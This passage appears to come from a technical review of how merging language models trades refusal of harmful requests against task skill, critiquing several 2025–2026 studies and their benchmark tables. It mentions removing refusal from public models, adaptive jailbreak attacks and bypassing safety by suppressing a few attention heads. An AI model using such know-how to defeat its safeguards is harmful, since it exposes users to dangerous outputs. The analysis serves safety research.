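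Yoshida and colleagues explain the damage with a proposition about the updates' lengths. If two updates are orthogonal and the first is δ times as long as the second, the cosine between their sum and the first update is δ/√(1 + δ²). When the first is a fifth as long as the second, the cosine is about 0.2, so the sum points almost entirely along the second. They infer that the merged model behaves like the specialist model that the longer update produces and loses the other skill.

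The angle does not support that inference, because the sum still contains the whole short update. In the linear approximation, the model's output changes by the short update's contribution plus the long update's, and the short update makes the same contribution as when it is applied alone. The long update can therefore harm performance on the short update's task only by changing the outputs on that task's inputs, which is the overlap term again.

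A merge can also fail when the two updates have equal lengths. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) scaled the updates of Qwen2.5-7B mathematics and coding models to the same length before averaging them. The two models solved 84% and 82% of GSM8K problems before merging, but the merged model solved 22%. MergeAlign also failed on this mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, although that merge combined it with a different model.

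Lee and colleagues predict such failures from the variance of the updates at each weight. Summed over all weights, this variance is a quarter of the sum of the updates' squared lengths when there are two orthogonal updates. A score that combines the variance with the merge coefficient flagged five of the seven merges that performed far worse than the base model, and none of the fifteen harmless ones. The frequency of sign disagreements between updates predicted failure in the wrong direction. These results suggest that the absolute size of the disturbance matters, as well as the ratio between the updates.

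### The Asymmetric Collapse experiment

Choudhary and colleagues studied two updates with a near-zero cosine between them and very different lengths. They fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google. They trained one on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a set of medical prompts graded from 0 to 3 for harmfulness, and the other on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, which teaches refusal of harmful requests, including disguised ones. Both runs used the same learning rate and three epochs.

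In each layer, the refusal update was four to five times as long as the classification update (0.84 to 1.41, compared with 0.20 to 0.35). Choudhary and colleagues used four methods to merge the models with equal weights. They repeated the experiment with a refusal model trained on only 9,000 examples, to match the size of the classification dataset. Each cell in the table gives the result with the full refusal data, then with the matched data.

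| Model | Harm classification accuracy | Refusal of adversarial harmful prompts | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classification parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal parent | 0.8%, 0.4% | 88.0%, 77.0% | 73.8%, 69.1% |
| Average | 12.7%, 10.5% | 81.1%, 58.8% | 81.0%, 81.9% |
| SLERP | 12.9%, 10.5% | 81.2%, 58.8% | 80.5%, 81.9% |
| TIES | 0.6%, 0.4% | 82.2%, 69.2% | 74.3%, 79.1% |
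| DARE with TIES | 0.8%, 20.0% | 85.3%, 29.2% | 72.9%, 92.4% |

With the full data, all four merged models still refused 81 to 85% of the adversarial harmful prompts, but none classified more than 12.9% of the medical prompts correctly. The plain average kept 88% of the refusal parent's gain over the base model, but only 16% of the classification parent's. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the refusal update. The mechanism is clear for TIES, which keeps the larger of two opposing changes, because the refusal update was larger in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

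### Whether size explains the collapse

For plain averaging, the explanation is incomplete, because averaging halves the classification update however long the refusal update is. The loss could come from this halving, the disturbance caused by the refusal update, or both. Adding only half of the classification update to the base model would separate the two causes. The refusal update would be irrelevant to the collapse if accuracy fell to about 13%, and responsible for it if accuracy stayed near 77%.

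Choudhary and colleagues do not report this control, and they leave a merge with updates of equal length and a search over merge coefficients to future work. In other studies, halving an update is often harmless by itself. Yoshida and colleagues found that CLIP models kept their accuracy over a broad range of reductions in a single update, and Farn and colleagues' Llama models improved at their tasks when merging shrank the domain update. If Gemma behaved similarly, the refusal update would be the main cause. However, the base CLIP model could already classify images to some extent, whereas the base Gemma model scored almost zero on CARES, so it depends entirely on the update to produce the right kind of answer.

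The run with matched data gives the size explanation little support. If that explanation were right, averaging with a smaller refusal update should have preserved more classification accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. Only DARE with TIES improved, to 20.0%, and its refusal rate dropped to 29.2%, almost the same as the base model's. Even with nearly all of the learned refusal gone, about three quarters of the classification gain was still missing. Choudhary and colleagues nevertheless read this run as causal support for their explanation. They show that large individual weight changes became about 40 times rarer, but they do not report the length of the new refusal update, so it is unclear how much of the imbalance remained.

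The size of the refusal update may better explain why refusal survived averaging. Averaging kept 88% of the refusal gain when the parent model trained to refuse had seen 262,000 examples, and 62% when it had seen 9,000. Longer training may make the update much larger than refusal requires, so that it still works when averaging halves it.

The merged models may score poorly because they rarely answer with a label, rather than because they no longer recognize harm. Guessing among the four harm levels would score 25%, so the base model, at 0.3%, must almost never give an answer that the test accepts as a label. The merged models probably have the same problem. If the averaged model were as accurate as its classification parent whenever it gave a label, it would need to give one on only 16% of prompts to score 12.7%. This explanation would fit with evidence cited in *Reading the Gate, Not the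 Interference* (2026) that merging disrupts how models follow format instructions. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the four labels would show whether it still recognizes harm.

The two goals may also require different replies to the same prompt. The classification parent refused only 0.8% of adversarial harmful prompts, probably because it answers most prompts with a harm level, which is not a harmful answer. If the prompts do not make clear which response is wanted, the datasets conflict on harmful medical requests, because one trains the model to give a harm level and the other trains it to refuse. A model trained jointly on both datasets would show how much of the loss is avoidable, but the experiment did not include one.

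Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the damage in the model's attention heads, the units in each layer that determine which earlier words influence the current one. For each model, they searched for a small set of heads that could preserve its performance when they replaced the output of all the others with an average. Of 104 heads, the classification parent needed 76 and the refusal parent 63, with 46 in common. The averaged model still needed 14 of the 17 heads used only by the refusal parent, but just 13 of the 30 used only by the classification parent. The lost heads were scattered across all depths. The loss may be an effect of the collapse and not its cause, since a model that rarely classifies correctly needs few heads to maintain that performance.

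### Conflict in particular attention heads

A more direct attempt to locate conflict starts before safety training. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, argue that most of the competence lost in safety training comes from changing a small group of heads. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives each head h a conflict score and then trains only the heads with low scores. The score multiplies two quantities:

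O(h) = ½[1 − cos(g_safety, g_skill)]

S(h) = exp(R_skill − R_safety)

C(h) = O(h) · S(h)

Here g_safety and g_skill are the gradients of the two losses with respect to that head's weights, computed on 500 harmful prompts and 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. O is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are at a right angle and 1 when they are opposed. Cai and colleagues obtain S by switching off each head in turn and recording how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change. R_skill and R_safety are the head's ranks on these two measures, scaled from 0 to 1. A head scores high if its gradients conflict and MMLU accuracy depends on it more than the refusal rate does.

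Gradients for safety and general knowledge are close to a right angle overall, like most pairs of finished updates, with mild opposition in some heads. When Cai and colleagues sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by O alone, the top quarter had an average O of 0.63, equivalent to a cosine of −0.26 or an angle of about 105°. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top quarter averaged 0.57, or about 98°. The average cosine over all heads was slightly positive in both models.

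The published averages also suggest that the scores left out the safety rank. When Cai and colleagues sorted heads by S alone, the lowest quarter averaged about 1.13. The two ranks have the same average over all heads, so under the stated formula the lowest quarter could not average more than 1. The published averages match exp(R_skill). If the researchers computed that instead, the low-conflict heads are mainly those that matter little for MMLU.

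To test the score, they divided each model's heads into four equal groups and trained one group at a time, so that each group's run changed the same number of weights. For comparison, they also trained a random quarter of the heads and, separately, all the heads. They used LoRA on the query projections, which determine what each head looks for in the earlier text, and trained on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, half harmful and half harmless. The general average in the table covers MMLU, a common-sense test, GSM8K and harder mathematics. The safety average is the share of harmful prompts the model resisted on three benchmarks. Results are means over three random seeds.

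| Model | Heads trained | GSM8K | General average | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 87.4 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| | All | 20.8 | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| | Random quarter | 75.7 | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| | High-conflict quarter | 68.8 | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 77.2 | 61.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 91.0 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| | All | 24.2 | 49.9 | 88.7 |
| | Random quarter | 71.4 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
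| | High-conflict quarter | 36.2 | 54.8 | 77.3 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 83.8 | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 27.8 | 35.5 | 50.1 |
| | All | 11.6 | 26.1 | 73.0 |
| | Random quarter | 19.4 | 30.9 | 66.1 |
| | High-conflict quarter | 19.0 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| | Low-conflict quarter | 18.8 | 32.5 | 65.1 |

In all three models, training the low-conflict heads preserved more general competence than training the high-conflict heads. This was also true when Cai and colleagues added gradient surgery.

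### How much the choice of heads matters

On Llama, most of the benefit came from training fewer heads. Training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them raised the GSM8K score by 55 points, and choosing the low-conflict quarter added only 1.5 more. The random quarter was also slightly safer. Choosing the low-conflict heads mattered more for the general average, where it added 3.5 points to the 21 gained from training fewer heads.

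Further runs on Llama make it hard to blame the collapse on the high-conflict heads. Training the three quarters of heads with the highest conflict scores left GSM8K at 73.2%. Training the last quarter as well, the supposedly safe heads, lowered it to 20.8%. Most of the loss came from training all the heads together, perhaps because of the total size of the change. This resembles Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result with rank-1 updates.

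The choice of heads mattered far more on Qwen, where the low-conflict group scored 83.8% on GSM8K and the other three groups scored between 30% and 36%. Three quarters of the heads produced these low scores, which doesn't fit a conflict confined to a few heads. Training only the low-conflict group also gave a lower safety score than training every head (81.5 against 88.7), so part of the trade-off remained. On Mistral, the corresponding safety scores were 65.1 and 73.0, and the low-conflict group did no better on GSM8K than the high-conflict group.

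Much of the GSM8K loss may come from a change in how the models answer. When Cai and colleagues trained every head of Qwen, its MMLU score fell by less than a point, while its GSM8K score fell by 67 points. The MMLU prompt asks for a single letter, whereas GSM8K problems usually need several steps of working. In Cai and colleagues' examples, models with all heads trained give a number without any working, or refuse a harmless question about babysitting pay. Such a change could appear in one training run and not another, which would make the groups look more different than they are.

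Which heads appear to conflict also depends on the questions used to rank them. When Cai and colleagues ranked Qwen's heads with 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, the high-conflict group scored 86.8% on GSM8K, the best of the four. When they ranked Llama's heads with 100 GSM8K problems, the group with the second-lowest scores reached 83.4%, while the group with the lowest scores reached 63.4%. They suggest that switching off one head at a time underestimates each head's importance for reasoning, because other heads can compensate. A developer trying to protect medical or coding skill could not assume that a ranking based on general-knowledge questions would identify the right heads.

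CAST has not been tried on merged models, and its experiments covered only query projections. They left out the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of a model's weights, although Xue and Mirzasoleiman could teach refusal by training those blocks alone. Restricting safety training to a few heads might also make the model's safeguards easier to defeat. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that existing safety training already relies on too few heads, so an attacker can bypass it by suppressing them. The paper proposes spreading refusal over more of the network.

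## Whether a different merging scheme removes the trade-off

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed that the common merging schemes they tested passed on a parent model's unsafe behaviour along with its skill. As a remedy, they generated synthetic safety examples and used them, together with examples of the skill, to guide the choice of merge settings. A search that scores only the skill does not favour settings that preserve refusal.

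Other researchers have since designed new schemes to prevent the loss. To test such a scheme, researchers merge the same parent models in different ways and compare the safety and competence scores. If one scheme gives a safer and more competent model than another, at least part of the other scheme's loss was avoidable. If it gives a safer but less competent model, it may only have reached a different point on the same trade-off curve. Published comparisons often report a single setting per scheme, so readers can easily mistake a different point on the curve for a better scheme.

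### Giving each update its own weights

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, blame the loss of safety on two faults in earlier schemes. These schemes judge a weight's importance by the size of its change, which is a poor guide to its effect on safety, and they let two updates change the same weight. LED-Merging has three steps:

1. Location: for each weight θ_j, average |θ_j · ∂L/∂θ_j| over a set of example questions and answers, where L is the loss. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The scheme computes it for both the base model and the fine-tuned model.
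2. Election: keep an entry of the update only if its weight ranks among the most important in both models.
3. Disjoint merging: if two updates have elected the same weight, drop that entry from both.

The scheme then multiplies what is left of each update by a merge coefficient and adds the result to the base weights. When two updates change the same weight, LED-Merging discards both changes, even if they agree, and leaves the weight at its base value, whereas TIES keeps the larger of two opposing changes.

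Ma, Liu and colleagues merged general instruction-tuned models, the safety parents, with models specialised in mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K. Model Stock averages the parents' weights and uses their geometry to set how far the merged model moves from the base.

| Model | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
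|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 21.5%, 81.1% | 54.8%, 50.2% | 28.3%, 52.2% |
| Mathematics parent | 42.0%, 79.0% | 46.0%, 75.4% | 45.8%, 64.2% |
| Model Stock | 36.0%, 59.7% | not scored, 35.4% | 20.0%, 27.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5%, 54.6% | 55.8%, 60.9% | 31.8%, 61.9% |
| TIES | 35.8%, 55.4% | 62.0%, 59.2% | 39.5%, 65.6% |
| LED-Merging | 21.0%, 49.9% | 16.0%, 50.3% | 13.8%, 44.0% |

On Llama-3-8B, Model Stock, task arithmetic and LED-Merging lie along one trade-off curve between attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy. Task arithmetic has an ASR 9.5 points lower than Model Stock's and accuracy 5.1 points lower. LED-Merging lowers ASR by another 5.5 points and accuracy by another 4.7. TIES has a slightly worse trade-off, with about the same ASR as Model Stock but lower accuracy.

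On these two tests, a developer would do better with the safety parent than with the LED-Merging model. Its solve rate is 31 points higher, and it gives a harmful answer to only two more of the 400 requests. The LED-Merging model does clearly better on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, where its ASR is 11.3%, compared with 18.7% for the safety parent.

Both parents solve about 80% of the GSM8K problems and every merge solves fewer than 60%, so a conflict between safety and mathematics can't explain the merges' low scores. The same happens on MATH, a harder test, where the parents score 24.6% and 36.7% and the merges score between 16% and 18%. Combining these two models damages their mathematics under every scheme compared. Part of the damage may be to the form of the answers, since Ma, Liu and colleagues found that some merged models repeat an answer endlessly.

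The choice of scheme mattered more in merges of the same safety parent with a coding model. LED-Merging did better than task arithmetic and TIES on both measures, with an ASR of 14.8% and 47.2% of the MBPP coding problems passed, compared with 38.0% and 37.8% for task arithmetic and 45.0% and 41.6% for TIES. Model Stock came close to LED-Merging, with 17.3% and 47.0%. But the safety parent passed only 1% of the MBPP problems, and several merges passed more than the coding parent's 33.6%, so the test was probably measuring whether a model used the expected format as well as whether it could program.

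### Safety gained by giving up mathematics

On Mistral-7B, LED-Merging produced a safer model than task arithmetic, with an ASR 40 points lower, but its accuracy was also more than 10 points lower. That accuracy was almost exactly the safety parent's, so the merge kept essentially none of the gain from mathematics training, whereas task arithmetic kept 42%. On the 13B model, LED-Merging lowered both ASR and accuracy by 18 points.

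In an experiment on Mistral, the trade-off arose at LED-Merging's disjoint step. Without this step, the merged model solved 72.9% of GSM8K problems, close to the mathematics parent's 75.4%, but its ASR was 63%. Adding the step lowered the ASR by 47 points and accuracy by 23. Ma, Liu and colleagues also varied the share of weights that could be elected for each update. Accuracy ranged from 42.4%, with an ASR of 7.75%, to 53.7%, with an ASR above 25%. LED-Merging therefore still trades accuracy for safety, but over a safer range than the published settings of the other schemes.

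The other schemes might reach that range too. Ma, Liu and colleagues gave task arithmetic a single scaling term, between 0.5 and 1, but let LED-Merging use a different share of weights for each update (0.1 to 0.4 for safety and 0.4 to 0.9 for mathematics). Task arithmetic with separate coefficients could also favour one parent model over the other. A fair comparison would vary the settings of both methods and plot the Pareto front for each.

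It is also unclear why the Mistral merge is so safe. Its ASR is 16%, compared with 46% and 55% for its parents, even though the method only removes parts of the parents' updates. A merged model that can no longer follow instructions can appear safe because it gives no usable answer, and Ma, Liu and colleagues left out the safety scores of some merges for that reason. The LED-Merging model has not deteriorated that far, since it solves half of the GSM8K problems. But Ma, Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the low ASR could partly reflect a model that also refuses harmless requests.

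### Five parents, one of them trained for safety

In the Llama and Mistral merges, the safety parents were general chat models. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained a parent specifically on safety data. They followed the design of *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark with five domains: mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual understanding and safety. For each domain, they fine-tuned a Qwen 3.5 model with LoRA on 10,000 examples, then merged the five models.

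The table shows the results when each parent stopped training at its lowest validation loss. Each cell gives the share of HarmBench requests the merged model refused (higher is safer), followed by its average accuracy in the other four domains. Greedy soup adds parents to an average one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the merged model's validation score.

| Scheme | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
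|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0%, 20.6% | 12.5%, 33.5% | 25.5%, 48.1% |
| Greedy soup | 6.0%, 24.3% | 12.5%, 36.6% | 23.0%, 56.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0%, 28.7% | 30.0%, 39.6% | 42.0%, 58.2% |
| TIES | 20.0%, 28.6% | 36.0%, 36.5% | 53.5%, 51.1% |
| DARE with TIES | 19.0%, 28.1% | 37.5%, 34.7% | 53.5%, 51.5% |

Task arithmetic dominates both averaging and greedy soup at every size, so much of the loss from those two schemes was avoidable. Averaging five models applies each update at a fifth of its strength, whereas MergeAlign applied its updates in full. Greedy soup chooses parents by their effect on accuracy, so it can leave out the safety parent. Hammoud and colleagues' synthetic safety examples address this problem.

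Choosing between task arithmetic and TIES still involves a trade-off in the two larger models. In the 4B model, TIES gave a refusal rate on harmful requests 11.5 points higher than task arithmetic did, but accuracy was 7 points lower. When Choudhary and colleagues merged a refusal model with a medical classifier, TIES also favoured refusal over classification. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that safety training changes a small, localised set of weights and that these changes survive TIES's trimming, but they did not test this explanation directly.

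They again compare the schemes at only one setting each. They chose the coefficient for task arithmetic from three values and fixed TIES to keep half of the entries. They don't report how often the safety parent or the original model refuses, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the safety training each merge preserved.

The ranking of the schemes depends on how long the parents trained. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained the 4B parents for three times as long, the TIES merge's refusal rate rose from 53.5% to 68.5%, while the plain average's fell from 25.5% to 17%. Longer training also made the TIES merges more accurate. With the best training length chosen separately for each domain, TIES reaches a refusal rate of 68.5% and an accuracy of 59.8%, and task arithmetic reaches 50% and 62.3%. No single merged model has either pair of scores, because the best lengths differ between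 domains. Still, the figures suggest that better-matched parents could reduce the accuracy lost by choosing TIES from 7 points to 2 or 3.

These results come from one model family and one LoRA recipe with a constant learning rate. Kozodoi and colleagues note that an earlier study of CLIP and T5 models found the opposite for TIES and DARE, which did worse when the parents trained longer.

### One donor merged into an aligned model

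Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, used a benchmark called SkillSafe-Bench to study merges that need no separate safety update. They merged each of three aligned models with two donors, one at a time. One donor was a version of the same model fine-tuned on mathematics, and the other was a public version that had lost most of its refusals. They used four schemes and five merge coefficients for each pairing, which produced 120 merged models. Two classifiers judged the replies to the 400 HarmBench requests, and a reply counted as harmful only if both classified it as harmful.

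The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the four schemes: task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES, and DARE with TIES.

| Aligned model (ASR before merging) | Donor | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (19.5%) | Mathematics | 14.7–18.0% | 8.3–10.0% | 10.5–12.0% |
| | Refusal removed | 24.2–26.8% | 46.0–48.0% | 60.3–61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (17.0%) | Mathematics | 6.8–8.3% | 6.8–7.7% | 7.2–8.0% |
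| | Refusal removed | 17.7–21.2% | 29.7–30.7% | 53.0–55.0% |
| Mistral-7B (48.3%) | Mathematics | 50.0–52.0% | 63.7–65.0% | 64.2–65.2% |
| | Refusal removed | 50.7–52.0% | 59.0–61.5% | 64.0–65.2% |

The four merging schemes never differ by more than 3.5 points in ASR, while changing the donor can move it by 50 points. The aligned model matters just as much. The mathematics donor lowered the ASR of Qwen and Llama but raised Mistral's by up to 17 points. Ma, Shi and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama to an error in scoring requests for copyrighted text. They conclude that the effect on safety comes from the donor's update, not the merging scheme.

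With a single donor, however, the schemes differ little. A weighted average of the aligned model and the donor, as in Farn and colleagues' merges, is the same as task arithmetic. At λ = 1, both return the donor. The table's 53.0% and 55.0% for Llama come from these two schemes, so noise alone can produce a two-point gap. With only one update, TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, so it only trims. Yu and colleagues found DARE's random dropping nearly harmless for ordinary fine-tuning updates. The agreement between schemes is therefore weak evidence about merges of two or more updates, where Kozodoi and colleagues found large differences.

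### Removing the part of an update that affects refusal

Ma, Shi and colleagues also propose SubSafe-Merge, a scheme that removes the part of a donor's update that would weaken refusal. They find this part by comparing the aligned model with a public copy altered to stop refusing. In each layer, the leading singular directions of the difference between the two models' weights form a refusal subspace. An update's overlap with this subspace is the share of its squared length that lies inside it. SubSafe-Merge uses the same orthogonal projection as Ponkshe and colleagues to remove the part inside the subspace, then multiplies the rest by λ and adds it to the aligned model.

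Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace in the whole alignment update, which also improves the model's mathematical ability. The difference that Ma, Shi and colleagues use isolates refusal much better. Removing its leading direction from Qwen raised the ASR from 20% to 64% but lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 80% to 79%.

Updates from training on mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law all had an overlap of about 0.001, roughly what a few random directions would contain. The donor without refusals had an overlap of 0.99, largely because it comes from the same source as the copy that defines the subspace. Other donors gave mixed results. The table shows merges into Qwen at λ = 0.6.

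| Donor | Overlap | ASR, ordinary merge | ASR, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, same source as the subspace | 0.99 | 46% | 18% |
| Refusal removed by another developer | 0.32 | 62% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 0.03 | 28% | 29% |
| Refusal removed by further training | 0.001 | 47% | 45% |

The projection brought the first donor's merge back to the aligned model's ASR of about 20%, partly repaired the second, and did not help the other two. A low overlap also does not mean that a donor is safe. In a survey of six public models whose makers had tried to remove refusal, five had an ASR between 42% and 68%, and their overlaps ranged from 0.002 or less to 0.99.

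The success with the first donor is also less informative than it looks. Ma, Shi and colleagues report that GSM8K accuracy stayed at 80%, but the aligned Qwen model already scored 80% before merging. If 99% of the donor's update lies in the subspace, the projection removes nearly all of the update and returns a model very close to the aligned one. SafeMERGE, which discards a layer's entire update if too much of it lies in the subspace, performed about equally well on this donor, with an ASR of 16.5% and a GSM8K score of 81%. Testing the trade-off properly requires a donor that both adds a skill and reduces safety.

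The mathematics donor for Mistral is such a case, since merging it raised the ASR from 48% to about 65%. But its overlap with the refusal subspace is only 0.0012, so the projection would leave it almost unchanged. An update can raise the ASR this much even when it lies almost entirely outside the directions that control refusal, just as orthogonal updates can interfere with each other.

### Fixed requests and adaptive attacks

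A scheme that does well on a fixed list of requests may still produce a model that attackers can easily manipulate. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested this on 50 of the HarmBench requests. Their first attack was an automated search that adjusts the wording of a request to suit the target model. At λ = 0.6, it raised the ASR of Qwen merged with the mathematics donor from 10% to 28%, but that of the corresponding Llama merge only from 6% to 12%. A second attack, which places each request in a misleading context, succeeded on 66 to 76% of requests for Qwen's mathematics merges and 22 to 24% for Llama's.

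On fixed requests, the two families had looked equally safe. Gemma-2-9B looked safest, with an ASR of 2% after merging, but the second attack raised this to 60%. The same attack had succeeded 64% of the time before merging, so Gemma's weakness did not come from the merge. The rates are imprecise because each is based on only 50 requests. The 95% interval around Qwen's 28%, for example, runs from 17% to 42%.

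The safety scores for LED-Merging and for Kozodoi and colleagues' merges also come from fixed requests, so the differences between schemes might shrink or grow under adaptive attacks. Settling this would require comparing schemes under such attacks, but Ma, Shi and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks almost entirely on task arithmetic.

### Searching each scheme's settings

*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing whole fronts. Its method, MOBO-Merge, searches a merging scheme's settings for merges that extend the scheme's front. After each evaluation, it fits a statistical model to predict the scores at untried settings and the uncertainty of those predictions. It then evaluates the setting with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. The scores measure instruction following, mathematics and coding,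 but not safety, so the results are only general evidence about merging.

Agarwal and colleagues compared three schemes. Linear merging of two models has one setting, the share of each model. Block-wise merging divides the layers into four groups and sets the share separately for each group. The version of TIES they tested also has four settings. Each search ran for 100 steps on 30% of the benchmark questions, and they then scored the best merges on the other 70%. The table gives the average hypervolume over ten runs, first for guided search and then for randomly chosen settings. Only values in the same row are comparable, because each row has its own reference point.

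| Models merged | Linear | TIES | Block-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, two skills | 0.066, 0.066 | 0.085, 0.074 | 0.074, 0.068 |
| Qwen3-4B, three skills | 0.013, 0.013 | 0.018, 0.015 | 0.016, 0.014 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two skills | 0.104, 0.102 | 0.115, 0.076 | 0.106, 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three skills | 0.043, 0.037 | 0.043, 0.006 | 0.063, 0.029 |

With guided search, TIES has the largest hypervolume in three of the four rows, and block-wise merging has the largest in the fourth, Llama with three skills. The differences are substantial, so changing the scheme can move the reachable front.

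Comparisons based on random search can easily mislead. For Llama with two skills, linear merging ranked first and TIES last when the settings were random, but TIES ranked first under guided search. Block-wise merging is identical to linear merging when all four groups of layers have the same share, so its reachable front can never be worse. Yet random search gave it a smaller hypervolume than linear merging in both Llama rows, because 100 trials did not find the better merges it could produce. A study that tries only a few settings for each scheme could also rank them wrongly, especially if some schemes have many settings.

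Whether a trade-off remained depended on the models. In the Qwen run that Agarwal and colleagues plot, all three schemes produced merges that beat both parents at instruction following and at mathematics. In the Llama run, which used the same schemes and tests, no merge matched the better parent on both skills at once. Each plot shows a single run, scored on the questions that guided the search, so selection may explain some of the Qwen merges' advantage.

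### Merging models or mixing their training data

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging models with training one model on mixed data. They applied direct preference optimization to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using public datasets of preferences for helpful, honest or harmless replies. For merging, they trained five models on different groups of these datasets and combined them using 13 schemes. For mixing, they trained one model on data from all the groups, using three methods to choose the proportions or filter out conflicting examples.

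The two strongest schemes, TSVM and RESM, work on whole weight matrices. TSVM splits each layer's update into singular components, keeps the largest, and makes the components from different models orthogonal before adding them. Yang and colleagues' RESM also varies the number of components kept in each layer and gives more weight to models whose updates contain many unusually large entries.

In the table, competence is the average of eight tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Salad-Bench tests safety, and OR-Bench tests over-refusal. Higher is better on every score. The last column averages the percentage gains over the starting model in helpfulness (the competence column), honesty and harmlessness (Salad-Bench and OR-Bench combined).

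| Model | Competence | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
| Mistral, starting model | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
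| Best data mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 42.6 | 61.0 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 0.6% |
| TSVM | 43.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging can match or beat mixing, but on each model only 4 of the 13 merging schemes had a larger average gain than the best mixture, and only TSVM and RESM did so on both. The gain for the Llama mixture appears to contain an arithmetic error. Its two safety scores average 71.1, but Yang and colleagues give 73.2. With the lower figure, the gain would be about 9%, which would widen the merged models' lead.

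RESM still involves a trade-off on Llama. Its average gain is higher than the best mixture's mainly because it refuses far fewer harmless requests, but it scores about two points lower on Salad-Bench and slightly lower on competence. A developer who cares most about those two scores would choose the mixture. OR-Bench also starts from only 27, so a point gained there is a much larger percentage gain than a point gained on Salad-Bench.

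On Mistral, RESM is better than the best mixture on competence and both safety scores, and worse only on honesty, by about half a point. Part of the mixture's loss of safety and competence was therefore avoidable, even though all the data was available during its training. The competence difference is less than one point, and Yang and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a jointly trained model is the best any method could achieve, because the way training combines the two goals can also cause losses.

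## Whether gradient surgery does better than a weighted sum

Joint training usually minimises a weighted sum of the safety and domain losses, so each step follows a weighted sum of their gradients, which partly cancel when they oppose each other. Gradient surgery removes the part of one gradient that opposes the other before the step. If this cancellation causes the trade-off between safety and competence, surgery should produce models that no weighted sum can match on both.

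### How surgery changes a training step

The best-known method is PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), from Yu, Kumar and colleagues' *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients are more than 90° apart, PCGrad replaces the first with

g_1′ = g_1 − (g_1 · g_2 / ‖g_2‖²) g_2

PCGrad subtracts the part of g_1 that opposes g_2, which leaves a vector at right angles to g_2. It corrects g_2 against the original g_1 in the same way, then adds the two results. If the gradients are 90° apart or less, it adds them unchanged.

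An earlier example had the losses S = 5(x − 1)² for safety and D = 5(x + y + 1)² for the domain skill. At the base, (0, 0), both losses are 5 and the gradients are (−10, 0) and (10, 10), which are 135° apart. Their plain sum is (0, 10), so a step with learning rate 0.01 leads to (0, −0.1), where the domain loss has fallen to 4.05 but the safety loss is still 5. PCGrad changes the safety gradient to (−5, 5) and the domain gradient to (0, 10), which add up to (−5, 15). A step with the same learning rate leads to (0.05, −0.15), where the domain loss is again 4.05 and the safety loss has fallen to 4.51.

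However, (−5, 15) is also 2 × (−10, 0) + 1.5 × (10, 10), the gradient of 2S + 1.5D. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that every PCGrad step is a step on some weighted sum of the losses. With two conflicting gradients at an angle φ, the weight on the first loss is

1 + |cos φ| · ‖g_2‖ / ‖g_1‖

PCGrad thus resets the weights at every step, and gives the loss with the shorter gradient the larger increase.

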